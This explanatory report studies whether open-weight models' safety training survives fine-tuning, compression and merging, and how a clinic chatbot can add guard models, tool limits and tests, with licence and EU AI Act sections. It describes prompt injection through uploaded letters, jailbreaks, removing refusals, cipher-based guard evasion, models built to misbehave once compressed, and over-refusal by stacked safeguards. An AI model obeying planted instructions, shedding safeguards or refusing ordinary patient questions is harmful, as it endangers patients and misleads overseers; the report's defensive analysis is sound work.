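The method evidently matters more than the number of bits, because three 4-bit formats gave very different results. This is fairly good news for the clinic, since Meta's smaller version of Glimmer uses a variant of Q4_K_M. That format stores some parts of the network more precisely, including some of the components where Guo and colleagues found refusals to be most sensitive. This might explain why it does better, though neither study tested this. Larger models may also lose less, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost about 21 points with GPTQ and the 1-billion-parameter one lost 68. However, Kadadekar rejected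 one of the six Q4_K_M models after further safety checks, and the tests used only single English messages.

Compression can also make a model refuse too much. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused an average of 18.6% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest at full precision and 19.1% at four bits. But one Qwen model refused 22.4 percentage points more often and another 15.2 points less often, so a deployer can't predict from the average what will happen to its own model. Other audits of compressed chat models also disagree about the direction of the effect, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

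Even a single model's average refusal rate can stay almost the same while its responses to individual prompts change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines compression of the cache, the working memory in which a model keeps what it has already read of a conversation. A deployer can compress the cache to save memory without touching the weights. With the cache at four bits, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 49.7% of 320 harmful prompts, down from 51.9%. It answered about 22 prompts it had previously refused and refused about 15 it had previously answered, a net loss of seven refusals. Gemma 2 9B hardly changed at four bits, but at two bits its refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. Meta sized its compressed versions of Glimmer to leave room for an uncompressed cache, so a clinic with a suitable graphics card has little reason to take this risk.

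A clinic that wants a fine-tuned Glimmer would probably need it compressed as well, because Meta publishes the full-precision weights for fine-tuning and the contractor would then have to make the result fit the clinic's card. Meta's degradation figures would no longer apply, even to accuracy. If fine-tuning had already brought refusals close to collapse, a rounding error that was harmless in Meta's own version might make them collapse.

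### Merging, learning during use and unofficial copies

Some people merge models, for example by averaging their weights, hoping to get the abilities of both. Casper and colleagues list merging among the changes known to impair safety. An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why. Adding the weight changes produced by safety training to a model made it safer, while adding those produced by harmful training made it less safe. Someone who merges a safe model with a capable but less safe one may therefore get some of the second model's unsafe behavior along with its abilities.

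Patients' messages do not change a model's weights unless the deployer collects the conversations and fine-tunes the model on them. Doing this every month would repeat the risk of fine-tuning each time and let patients influence the training data. A filter might miss bad examples. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that two safety filters blocked far fewer harmful texts when harmless material surrounded them. Some products instead save notes from one conversation to the next. This does not change the weights, but an instruction planted in the notes can affect later conversations.

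Deployers also run models that third parties have changed. Within months of Glimmer's release, Hugging Face hosted compressed copies that Meta had not made. *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4*, by the user Preyazz, describes a copy reduced from 56 to 22 gigabytes. Preyazz checked only that it wrote coherent text and stopped where it should, and the page includes the note "Full accuracy suite not yet run". The page for a model called *Optime 30B* has the same table of 0.2% and 1.0% degradation as Meta's card. Those figures are Meta's measurements of its own files, but a hurried reader could take them for tests of Optime.

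An unofficial copy can also be malicious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites research on models built to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed. A deployer who tested such a model before compressing it would find nothing wrong. The developer's own compressed file is free and avoids most of this risk.

### Keeping or restoring refusals

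The easiest way to keep the model's refusals is not to fine-tune it. If the clinic only wants the chatbot to sound like its reception desk, adding a few sample letters to the written instructions may be enough, and the weights stay as Meta released them.

If the clinic does need fine-tuning, the contractor can limit how much of the model it changes. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

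W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r sets the size of the small matrices and α sets the strength of the change. One of Glimmer's larger matrices has 6,656 by 19,968 weights, or about 133 million. With r = 16, LoRA instead trains about 426,000 numbers, 0.3% as many. Deployers mostly choose LoRA because it needs fewer computing resources, and Guo and colleagues found that it also reduced the early loss of refusals. A technique that steers training towards weights where small changes matter less also reduced this loss, but it needs roughly twice the computation. Both protected less as the amount of data grew, and Wang and colleagues recorded a collapse in refusals in a model fine-tuned with LoRA. Ten years of letters may be too much data for either technique to protect refusals.

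Another approach, constrained fine-tuning, protects the opening words directly. As An and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the training update for each token by

2σ(−βr), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, r is the logarithm of how much more likely the token has become than in the original model, and β sets how strictly the method limits change. At the start r is 0 and the multiplier is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once a token has become four times as likely, r is about 1.4. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is still 0.93, but with β = 2 it is 0.12, and the token's probability almost stops rising. The designers set β high for the first few tokens and low for the rest. The contractor has to run the original model alongside the new one, which adds computation. The method also limits any change to how replies begin, including changes the clinic may have wanted, such as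 a warm greeting.

An and colleagues propose a method that compares the model with two others, one safe and one deliberately made unsafe. It suppresses learning from words to which the unsafe model gives a much higher probability than the safe one does. The method suits data that might contain hidden harmful text. But where the two comparison models give similar probabilities, training proceeds almost as usual, so the method would probably do little for a clinic whose letters are all harmless. The clinic would also need someone to build the unsafe model.

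Refusals can often be restored afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored them, which fits their evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. The contractor could also mix such examples into the letters from the start. Either way, somebody has to write harmful requests with good responses, and include harmless requests that resemble them so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. A model that again refuses harmful requests on one test may still have lost other behaviours that Meta trained into it, such as asking before it cancels an appointment.

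It is therefore plausible that safety training survives when a clinic runs one of Meta's own compressed versions, although Meta's accuracy figures don't prove it. Until the clinic has tested a model it has fine-tuned, it should assume that the safety training didn't survive.

### Deliberate removal

Deliberately removing a model's refusals mainly endangers the public. In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of models on Hugging Face fine-tuned to have no safeguards at about 7,000.

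Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make this laborious enough that fewer people manage it. Some methods resemble the min-max training used against jailbreaks, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. The developer looks for weight changes that bring back harmful behaviour, then trains the model to make those changes less effective. Like training against jailbreaks, this protects best against the kinds of attack the developer simulated, and most methods have covered only a narrow range.

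Many of these defences withstood thousands of harmful training examples in their designers' own tests but failed when other researchers attacked them. The best lasted only several hundred training steps. Longer-lasting defences tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute writes that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

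An honest deployer shouldn't expect much from this work either. The tests check whether a model keeps its safety training when someone trains it on harmful data. A model that passes might still stop refusing harmful requests after a contractor trains it on harmless text such as friendly letters.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

If a developer removes texts on a subject such as biological weapons before pre-training, the model learns less about that subject. Someone who later removes the model's refusals would have to teach it the subject from scratch.

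Filtering harmful documents out of the training data has produced the best measured gains in tamper resistance. In work by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. To keep the computation that low, the team accepted a filter that also discarded many harmless documents.

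Making a safeguard ten times harder to remove may still give little protection. If removal takes $5 of rented computing time, a tenfold increase raises the price to $50. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training data, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject and the filtering method. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to work better than removing a niche topic, and filtering does little to teach lasting habits such as refusing or being polite. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Wallace and colleagues in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. A filtered model can also use information it receives after training. The Oxford collaboration's filtered model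 could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers, and many models can now search the web.

Filtering gives an honest deployer one benefit: if the contractor accidentally weakens a well-filtered model's refusals, the model will still contain little information about building a biological weapon. But the clinic is worried about information its chatbot needs. The chatbot must have information about sleeping tablets to explain the leaflet, and it must read the letters patients upload, so no filter could remove the danger of a careless answer about either.

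### Testing the worst case before release

A developer about to release a model's weights needs to know what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. The developer can find out by training a copy to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible at a dangerous task, then measuring whether the copy would give a malicious user substantial help.

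OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and cyberattack. The fine-tuned model remained below the "High" threshold. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The UK AI Security Institute calls such tests a crucial step for open-weight releases.

The result is informative if OpenAI tried at least as hard as a real attacker would. OpenAI had the advantage in skill and computing power and knew the model better than anyone, so its failure to reach the threshold is decent evidence that most attackers would fail too. The result is weaker evidence about methods OpenAI did not try. Casper and colleagues point out that results vary with the training data and settings, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. They add that changes other than fine-tuning,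 including merging and compression, can impair safety. The test also cannot rule out harm in a subject it did not cover, such as fraud.

The test is also limited to what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025. In later years, attackers will have better training data, better methods and better tools to connect the model to. A worse result in a later test would come too late to undo the release, because people were already downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

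## What the deployer can add and test

The fourth premise is that the deployer can check whether the developer's training protects it. The clinic can learn a little from the developer's documents and much more by testing its own chatbot. The clinic can also add safeguards that work even where the training fails.

### What model cards leave out

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields about safety and 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. The team identified safety topics by searching for keywords, some as general as "capabilities" and "availability", so a card could be counted as covering information security even if it contained almost nothing about it. More popular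 models did not have fuller safety documentation.

Many model cards include a warning that the model may produce harmful content, but don't describe the test, the attacks or the failures behind it. Cards also rarely list the other models used in training, for example to write training examples or score the model's answers. A deployer then can't tell whether a model's refusals come from its own developer or were copied, along with their blind spots, from another developer's model.

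Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to fill these gaps. In it, the developer would name the upstream models, explain their influence, and state for each stage of training whether people or AI supplied the feedback. The developer would also describe how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrases, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and give the size of the test, the judge and the date. The card would end with known failures, untested areas, and a notice that the results apply only to this release and that anyone who modifies the model must test it again after fine-tuning.

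This would help the clinic, because an empty row for jailbreaks is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. But the template makes numerical benchmarks optional, so a developer could tick "resists role-play jailbreaks" without giving a success rate. It has no entry for over-refusal, and its items on prompt injection cover commands that a user types but not instructions hidden in a letter. Developers would also be reporting on themselves, which is why Chae and colleagues also recommend outside audits. They respond to the objection that people ignore mandatory disclosures by saying that the readers of model cards are technically capable. That is true of a software company but not necessarily of a clinic manager. Even a perfect card would describe the model Meta released, not the contractor's modified version.

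### How guard models work

A guard model is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The clinic can use one to filter inputs, outputs or both. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends checking all inputs and outputs against the deployer's own content guidelines, and warns that no single guardrail prevents every risk.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and reads text and images. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists which of 14 categories the text violates, among them self-harm, privacy and weapons. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, Meta found in some internal tests that filtering inputs prevented more violations than filtering outputs but also caused more refusals. For example, an input filter might block the patient's question about her sleeping tablets as a sign of self-harm, while an output filter would let the chatbot respond and block the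 response only if it was unsafe.

The clinic could not use Llama Guard's standard categories unchanged. One of them, "Specialized Advice", covers answers that contain specialised medical advice, so the guard might block the chatbot's explanation of a leaflet. The same category covers answers that present dangerous activities as safe, so the clinic would lose that check if it ignored the category.

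Google's ShieldGemma, a family of guard models built on Gemma 2, covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. It has no privacy category, so it is not designed to detect another patient's diagnosis in an answer.

Meta's Prompt Guard looks for attacks, whatever their subject. In an example from *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an order to ignore previous instructions and supply something unsafe gets a jailbreak score of 1.000, and a harmless text gets 0.001. The model reads only 512 tokens at a time, so the clinic's software would have to cut a long letter into pieces and score each one. The pieces should overlap, because a planted instruction split between two of them might look harmless in both.

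Llama Guard and ShieldGemma learned their categories in training. Some newer guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, instead read a policy that the deployer supplies with each message. The clinic's policy could let the chatbot repeat the dose printed in a leaflet but not suggest a higher one. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares several guards with one built at the bank Capital One. It uses five public safety tests and a sixth made of policies that the Capital One guard had not seen in training. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

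| Guard | F1, all six tests | F1, unseen policies | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 0.8 s |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 55.0% | 71.2% | 1.3 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low reasoning | 90.5% | 86.7% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 77.7% | 63.0 s |
| ADAGUARD, choosing when to reason | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.5 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 90.3% | 88.8% | 3.9 s |

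Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and less accurate. The general-purpose Gemma 4, given the policies and asked for a verdict, did as well as the specialised guards. This result is more credible because it doesn't favour the bank's own product. The times come from tests on four data-centre graphics cards, so a clinic with a single card could expect longer waits.

### How often guards are wrong

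Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models built by others. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and 5,000 responses to them from four models, each containing reasoning and an answer. Many of the harmful prompts used one of ten attack strategies.

| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 62.9% |
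| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 84.2% |

Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by missing harmful text, and ShieldGemma by flagging harmless text. The differences among the four best guards are too small to base a choice on, because most of the labels used as correct answers came from a majority vote of three AI models. Even the best guards did badly when an attacker encoded the request, for instance with a simple cipher, and PolyGuard's F1 score on answers dropped to 29.9%.

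A filter's accuracy also varies by language. In Meta's own test of output filtering, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, including Spanish and Hindi, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

A guard with good scores can still produce mostly false alarms. In the test by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. If the clinic received 1,000 messages a month, five of them harmful, PolyGuard would at those rates catch four or five of the harmful messages and flag about 90 harmless ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged message would turn away many patients to stop a few attackers. The clinic could instead let the chatbot answer flagged messages with its tools switched off, or offer their senders a telephone number.

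False-alarm rates differ greatly between tests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts but detected just 54% of jailbreaks collected from real use. Both papers propose a competing tool, so their authors had some reason to choose tests on which Llama Guard does poorly. A clinic should expect more false alarms than a general chatbot gets, because ordinary clinical terms overlap with words associated with harm, as *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) points out.

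Most guards also judge wording without information about the patient. A 400 mg dose of ibuprofen, to use an example from *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has impaired kidneys or takes warfarin. The researchers gave guard models prescriptions together with patient profiles. ShieldGemma 9B caught 93.4% of the unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 60.9% of the safe ones, while the original Llama Guard caught 0.3% of the unsafe ones. Neither developer had built its guard for this task. After training on patient profiles, ShieldGemma caught 96.8% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged 14.9% of the safe ones.

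No standard filter can therefore determine whether a dose is safe for the woman with the sleeping tablets. It would be safer for the chatbot to quote the leaflet, warn her not to exceed the dose and refer her to a pharmacist.

### The arithmetic of layers

How much a filter helps depends on how many attacks it misses among those that get past the model's own training. Suppose 5% of attacks get past the training and the filter misses 20% of all attacks. If it also misses 20% of that 5%, then 1% of attacks get through both. But if it misses 80% of them, 4% get through, even though it catches most of the attacks the model would have refused anyway.

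Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that face the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each safeguard fails, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, both safeguards fail 1% of the time if the correlation is zero, and 4% of the time if it is about 0.34. The maximum is 5%, when the filter misses everything that gets past the model. Some correlation is likely, since a disguise that gets a request past one language model may well get it past another.

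In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested individual and paired safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. Yang also paired a judge with 174 fixed rules that search for patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

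This favours combining different kinds of safeguard over adding a second guard model. However, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set from areas they did not target. The experiment also did not include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can word an action to avoid them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did let the attacker adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old model with weak safety training. A guard model alone cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six together cut it only to 57%, not the 47% expected from their separate results. The guard model worked less well when a language model rewrote the prompts instead. Those attacks succeeded 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

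Adding layers also increases refusals of legitimate requests. If the model refuses 5% of patients' legitimate questions and a filter independently blocks 5%, nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²) go unanswered. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna alone failed to answer 8% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With all seven safeguards, it failed to answer 83%. The full set also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a second collection. Part of the increase came from safeguards interfering with each other, since the combination refused prompts that no single safeguard had refused. The clinic should add a layer only if a test of the whole system shows that the layer stops something the others miss.

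### Limits on tools and data

The clinic can get some of its best protection by restricting what the chatbot can do. The chatbot needs the letter a patient uploads and that patient's appointments, but not anyone else's records. If the clinic's software never gives the model another patient's letter, no jailbreak can make the model reveal it.

The software has to take the patient's identity from the login and not from the conversation, or the false inspector could type somebody else's name. The booking tool can apply the same rule and reject any request to change another patient's appointment. The chatbot doesn't need a tool that sends email, and having one would give a planted instruction a way to get information out. These limits are ordinary program code, so they work equally well with Meta's Glimmer, the contractor's fine-tuned version or a copy that refuses nothing.

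An agent that follows planted instructions can still misuse the permissions it has left. *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes LlamaFirewall, a free set of tools from Meta that checks for jailbreaks, hijacked goals and security flaws in code that an agent writes. Its designers argue that filtering inputs and outputs is not enough for agents, because tool use gives attackers new ways to divert them. The clinic could add such a monitor, but if the monitor is a language model, it may miss the same attacks that the chatbot misses.

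The clinic can require a person to confirm actions that nobody can undo. Cancelling an appointment is one such action, because another patient may take the slot within minutes. Before the calendar changes, the website could show the date and time of the appointment with a button to cancel it. The booking software should write that message, because a model following a planted instruction might describe the cancellation as a reminder.

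In Meta's test, planted instructions diverted Glimmer 28.4% of the time. If one patient in ten pressed the button without reading, about 2.8% of such attacks would lead to a cancellation. The two failures may be correlated here too, because a letter that diverts the model could also tell the patient to expect a message and approve it. If the website requires confirmation of every small step, more patients will stop reading.

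Staff can also confirm actions, but only when they are at work. In Yang's experiment, the AI judges could refer an action to a human instead of deciding, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted such referrals as caught or missed. If the clinic's chatbot refers an action to reception at two in the morning, the action should wait until somebody has looked at it, and a patient with an urgent problem should see an emergency number straight away.

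### Who runs the filters when the clinic rents the model

A clinic that buys access to a model from a host may still have to filter the traffic itself. NVIDIA, for example, leaves guardrails for Muse Glimmer to the deployer and offers Llama Guard 4 as a separate model. A clinic that used both would have to write software that sends each message and answer to Llama Guard 4 and acts on the result.

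Other hosts may make different arrangements, so the clinic should ask for the details in writing: which filter the host runs, whether it checks inputs, outputs or both, and whether the clinic can change the categories. A host that serves the general public may have settings that block ordinary medical questions. The clinic should also ask what happens when the filter breaks down, since some systems would then block every message and others would let every message through.

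A host can also change the model without the customer noticing. Yang requested one version of a closed model and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model-name field in each response. The same could happen with a rented open model, and the clinic would then have tested a model its patients no longer use.

### A test for the clinic

For Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA recommends testing both the separate parts and the complete system with data from the intended use. The clinic should therefore test the chatbot as patients will use it, with the same fine-tuned and compressed weights, written instructions, filters, tools and temperature setting. Testing with invented patients and a copy of the calendar keeps mistakes from affecting anyone.

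| Test | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | The dose on a leaflet, or a harmless question with alarming words in it | A wrong answer or a refusal |
| Dangerous requests | A patient who hints at an overdose | Harmful detail, or a refusal that offers no help |
| Jailbreaks | The false inspector, over several messages | The chatbot does what he asks |
| Planted instructions | An uploaded letter that orders a cancellation | A change in the test calendar, or a request to the patient to approve one |
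| Confidentiality | A husband asks for his wife's results | Any information about her |

The clinic should run every row in each language its patients use. Native speakers should write the prompts. If an AI model judges the responses, native speakers should also check a sample of its verdicts.

A count of refusals would miss much of what matters. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored answers to 1,100 high-risk medical questions on whether the answer was unsafe, whether it contained harmful instructions that someone could follow, whether any refusal was adequate, and whether the answer offered safe help. A flat refusal to the patient with the sleeping tablets would pass the first two checks but do badly on safe help.

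The same study shows that fine-tuning on respectable data can make a model much less safe. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, while a version that others had fine-tuned for medicine gave them to 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model gave them to only 4.8%, so the clinic can't know how much fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety without testing it.

The clinic should repeat the whole test after any change to the weights, the compression, the instructions, the filter, the tools or the host. If it reuses the same prompts, staff can compare the answers one by one and find new failures even if the average score is unchanged. It should also keep some prompts from the contractor, who might otherwise adjust the chatbot to pass those prompts but few others.

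### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the clinic runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 300 trials pass is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence comes from solving

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a test produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A clinic with 1,000 conversations a month could therefore have ten failures a month even after 300 trials without one, assuming real conversations resemble the trials. It would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. If it saw three failures in 300 trials, the limit would be about 2.6%.

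The limit for each kind of problem is looser. If the clinic divides its 300 trials equally among the five rows of the table, each row gets 60, and 60 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9%. For something as serious as revealing another patient's records, the clinic should rely on withholding the records and use the test to check that the software does so.

The trials also have to be independent. A model may resist thirty rewordings of one trick for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than thirty different tricks would. In the extreme case, where all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, 300 trials based on ten tricks count as only ten, and the limit is then 26%.

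Even 3,000 independent trials would provide little evidence of how well a system resists attackers who adapt. The calculation holds only if future attacks resemble a random sample from the same source as the test. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 random prompts is enough for an attacker who can find it.

*aiXamine* (2026) shows how far apart the two measurements can be. Against a collection of known jailbreaks, Gemini 3 scored 94.9 out of 100 for robustness and Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.7. Against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the target, Gemini scored 20.0 and Qwen 99.0. A clinic that saw only the first pair of scores would have had no reason to expect the second pair to differ so much.

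The clinic therefore needs a separate test in which a skilled person or an automated attacker can change tactics. The tester should have a copy of the weights to practise on, because a real attacker would have one. A failed attack doesn't prove safety, but the clinic can record who tried, with which methods and for how long. For example, it could report that two testers tried for five days to cancel another patient's appointment and failed, which is more informative than a percentage whose source nobody can reconstruct.

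### Logging, and replacing a faulty model

Some failures will appear only after launch. To investigate one, the clinic needs a record of the patient's message, any letter the model read, the answer, the filter's result and every use of a tool. The record should also identify the versions of the model, the filter and the written instructions. Without this record, staff who learn that a certain kind of letter triggers cancellations could not find the patients already affected. The record will contain medical information, so the clinic should limit who can read it and decide in advance when to delete it.

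The clinic should also prepare for faults. It needs a separate off switch for each tool, a telephone number or web form that patients can use instead, and a copy of the last version that passed its tests. One staff member should be assigned to check Meta's download page for corrected files.

Suppose a receptionist then discovers that letters laid out like laboratory reports can get the chatbot to cancel appointments. She turns off the cancellation tool and leaves the rest running. Staff search the logs for similar letters, call the patients whose appointments disappeared, and add the letters to the test set. A stricter rule in the booking software may fix the fault. If the fix requires a new model, they can't assume that a later version is safer, since Gemma 3 resisted attacks less well than Gemma 2. If Meta publishes corrected weights for Glimmer, the contractor has to repeat the fine-tuning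 and compression on them, and the clinic has to rerun the whole test before it turns the tool back on.

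## What licences and laws assign to developers and deployers

Suppose one of the cancelled appointments was for a scan, and the patient's illness got worse because of the delay. She may claim compensation from the clinic, and the clinic may want Meta to pay part of it. The clinic's claim against Meta depends first on the licence that came with the weights. The patient never accepted that licence, so her rights depend on the law.

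### Apache 2.0

Meta released Muse Glimmer, and Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may run, change, host or sell these models for any purpose without paying a fee. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they changed. These conditions apply to the contractor who delivers a fine-tuned model to the clinic, but not to a clinic whose patients only use the model through a website.

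Under Apache 2.0 the developer supplies the model "as is", without a warranty. The user alone decides whether the model suits their purpose, and accepts the risk. The developer also excludes liability for all damages, unless it has agreed otherwise in writing or the law requires otherwise. Many countries don't let a company escape liability for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. If Glimmer obeys an instruction hidden in a letter, the clinic can't claim under the licence that Meta broke a promise, even though Meta trained the model to resist such instructions.

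Anyone who passes on the model may sell their own warranty, as long as it doesn't bind the developer. That is the clinic's best chance of getting a useful warranty. The clinic could, for example, require the contractor to deliver a fine-tuned model that passes the clinic's tests, and to repair it for free if it doesn't.

### The Llama and Muse licences

Some of Meta's other models have stricter terms. The table compares Apache 2.0 with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

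| Term | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None |
| Damages excluded | All kinds, including direct damages | Lost profits and indirect, consequential or punitive damages |
| Claims by outsiders against the developer | No duty to cover them | The deployer must cover them |
| Permitted use | Any purpose | Only uses that comply with the law and Meta's use policy |
| Large businesses | No special terms | Need Meta's permission if they had over 700 million monthly users at Llama 4's release |
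| Hosting for others | Allowed | Allowed, with a copy of the licence and a "Built with Llama" notice |
| Termination | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the model | Meta may end the licence for a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

The indemnity, a duty to cover outsiders' claims, could cost a deployer the most. If the patient sued Meta over a chatbot built on Llama 4, Meta could demand that the clinic pay for the claim. The indemnity applies to any claim "arising out of or related to" the clinic's use, with no exception for flaws that Meta caused. The clinic would have to dispute the licence in a California court, under California law. It could argue that the indemnity doesn't cover claims that arrive after the licence ends, because Meta doesn't list it among the clauses that survive termination.

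Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is part of the Llama 4 licence. It forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires deployers to tell users about any known dangers of their system. It also withholds the rights to Meta's multimodal models, which read images as well as text, from companies based in the EU. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a clinic in Lyon has no licence to run either, although it may use a product that somebody else has built on one.

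Muse Spark Open has a new licence, the Muse Model License. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

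The ban on use in critical infrastructure could affect the clinic, because the US government counts health care among its critical infrastructure sectors. Whether an appointment chatbot falls under the ban depends on how the licence defines critical infrastructure. The clinic should check that definition before it builds anything, and look for an indemnity like the one in the Llama licence.

A clinic that rents a model also has a contract with the host. When NVIDIA hosts Glimmer on its own servers, it applies trial terms to the service and a separate NVIDIA agreement to the model, in addition to Meta's Apache licence. A clinic shouldn't assume that a trial service is suitable for real patients' data. If it pays for a commercial service, it can try to negotiate who pays when a filter fails or the host changes the model.

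### The legal force of a model card

Developers give most of their safety advice in model cards, which are not contracts. A clinic could ignore all of Meta's advice on guardrails and testing and still comply with Apache 2.0. It could also let a 16-year-old use its chatbot, because the licence doesn't include the model card's minimum age of 18.

The advice can still matter in court. If the clinic's chatbot cancels appointments without asking anyone, the patient's lawyer can point out that Meta recommended human confirmation for irreversible actions. The clinic would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

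### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as Glimmer, from AI systems, such as the clinic's chatbot. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. A system's provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

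A clinic that commissions its own chatbot is probably the system's provider as well as its deployer. If it bought a finished chatbot sold under the supplier's name, it would be only the deployer. This matters because providers have most of the duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a deployer can take on a provider's duties by rebranding another company's system, substantially modifying it or putting it to a high-risk use.

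According to the trade news site PPC Land, the European Commission makes the company that built a model responsible for the model, and the business that builds it into a system responsible for the system. If the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, a business that puts the model into a product for the EU may have to take over responsibility for the model too. Llama 4 does not fit this exception neatly, because Meta refuses licences to companies based in the EU but lets people there use products that contain the model.

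### What model developers owe

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or certain other outputs, as the European Commission explains. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and four to work out how the weights should change. A model with Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters passes 10^23 after about 560 billion tokens, and developers now usually train models of this size on several trillion.

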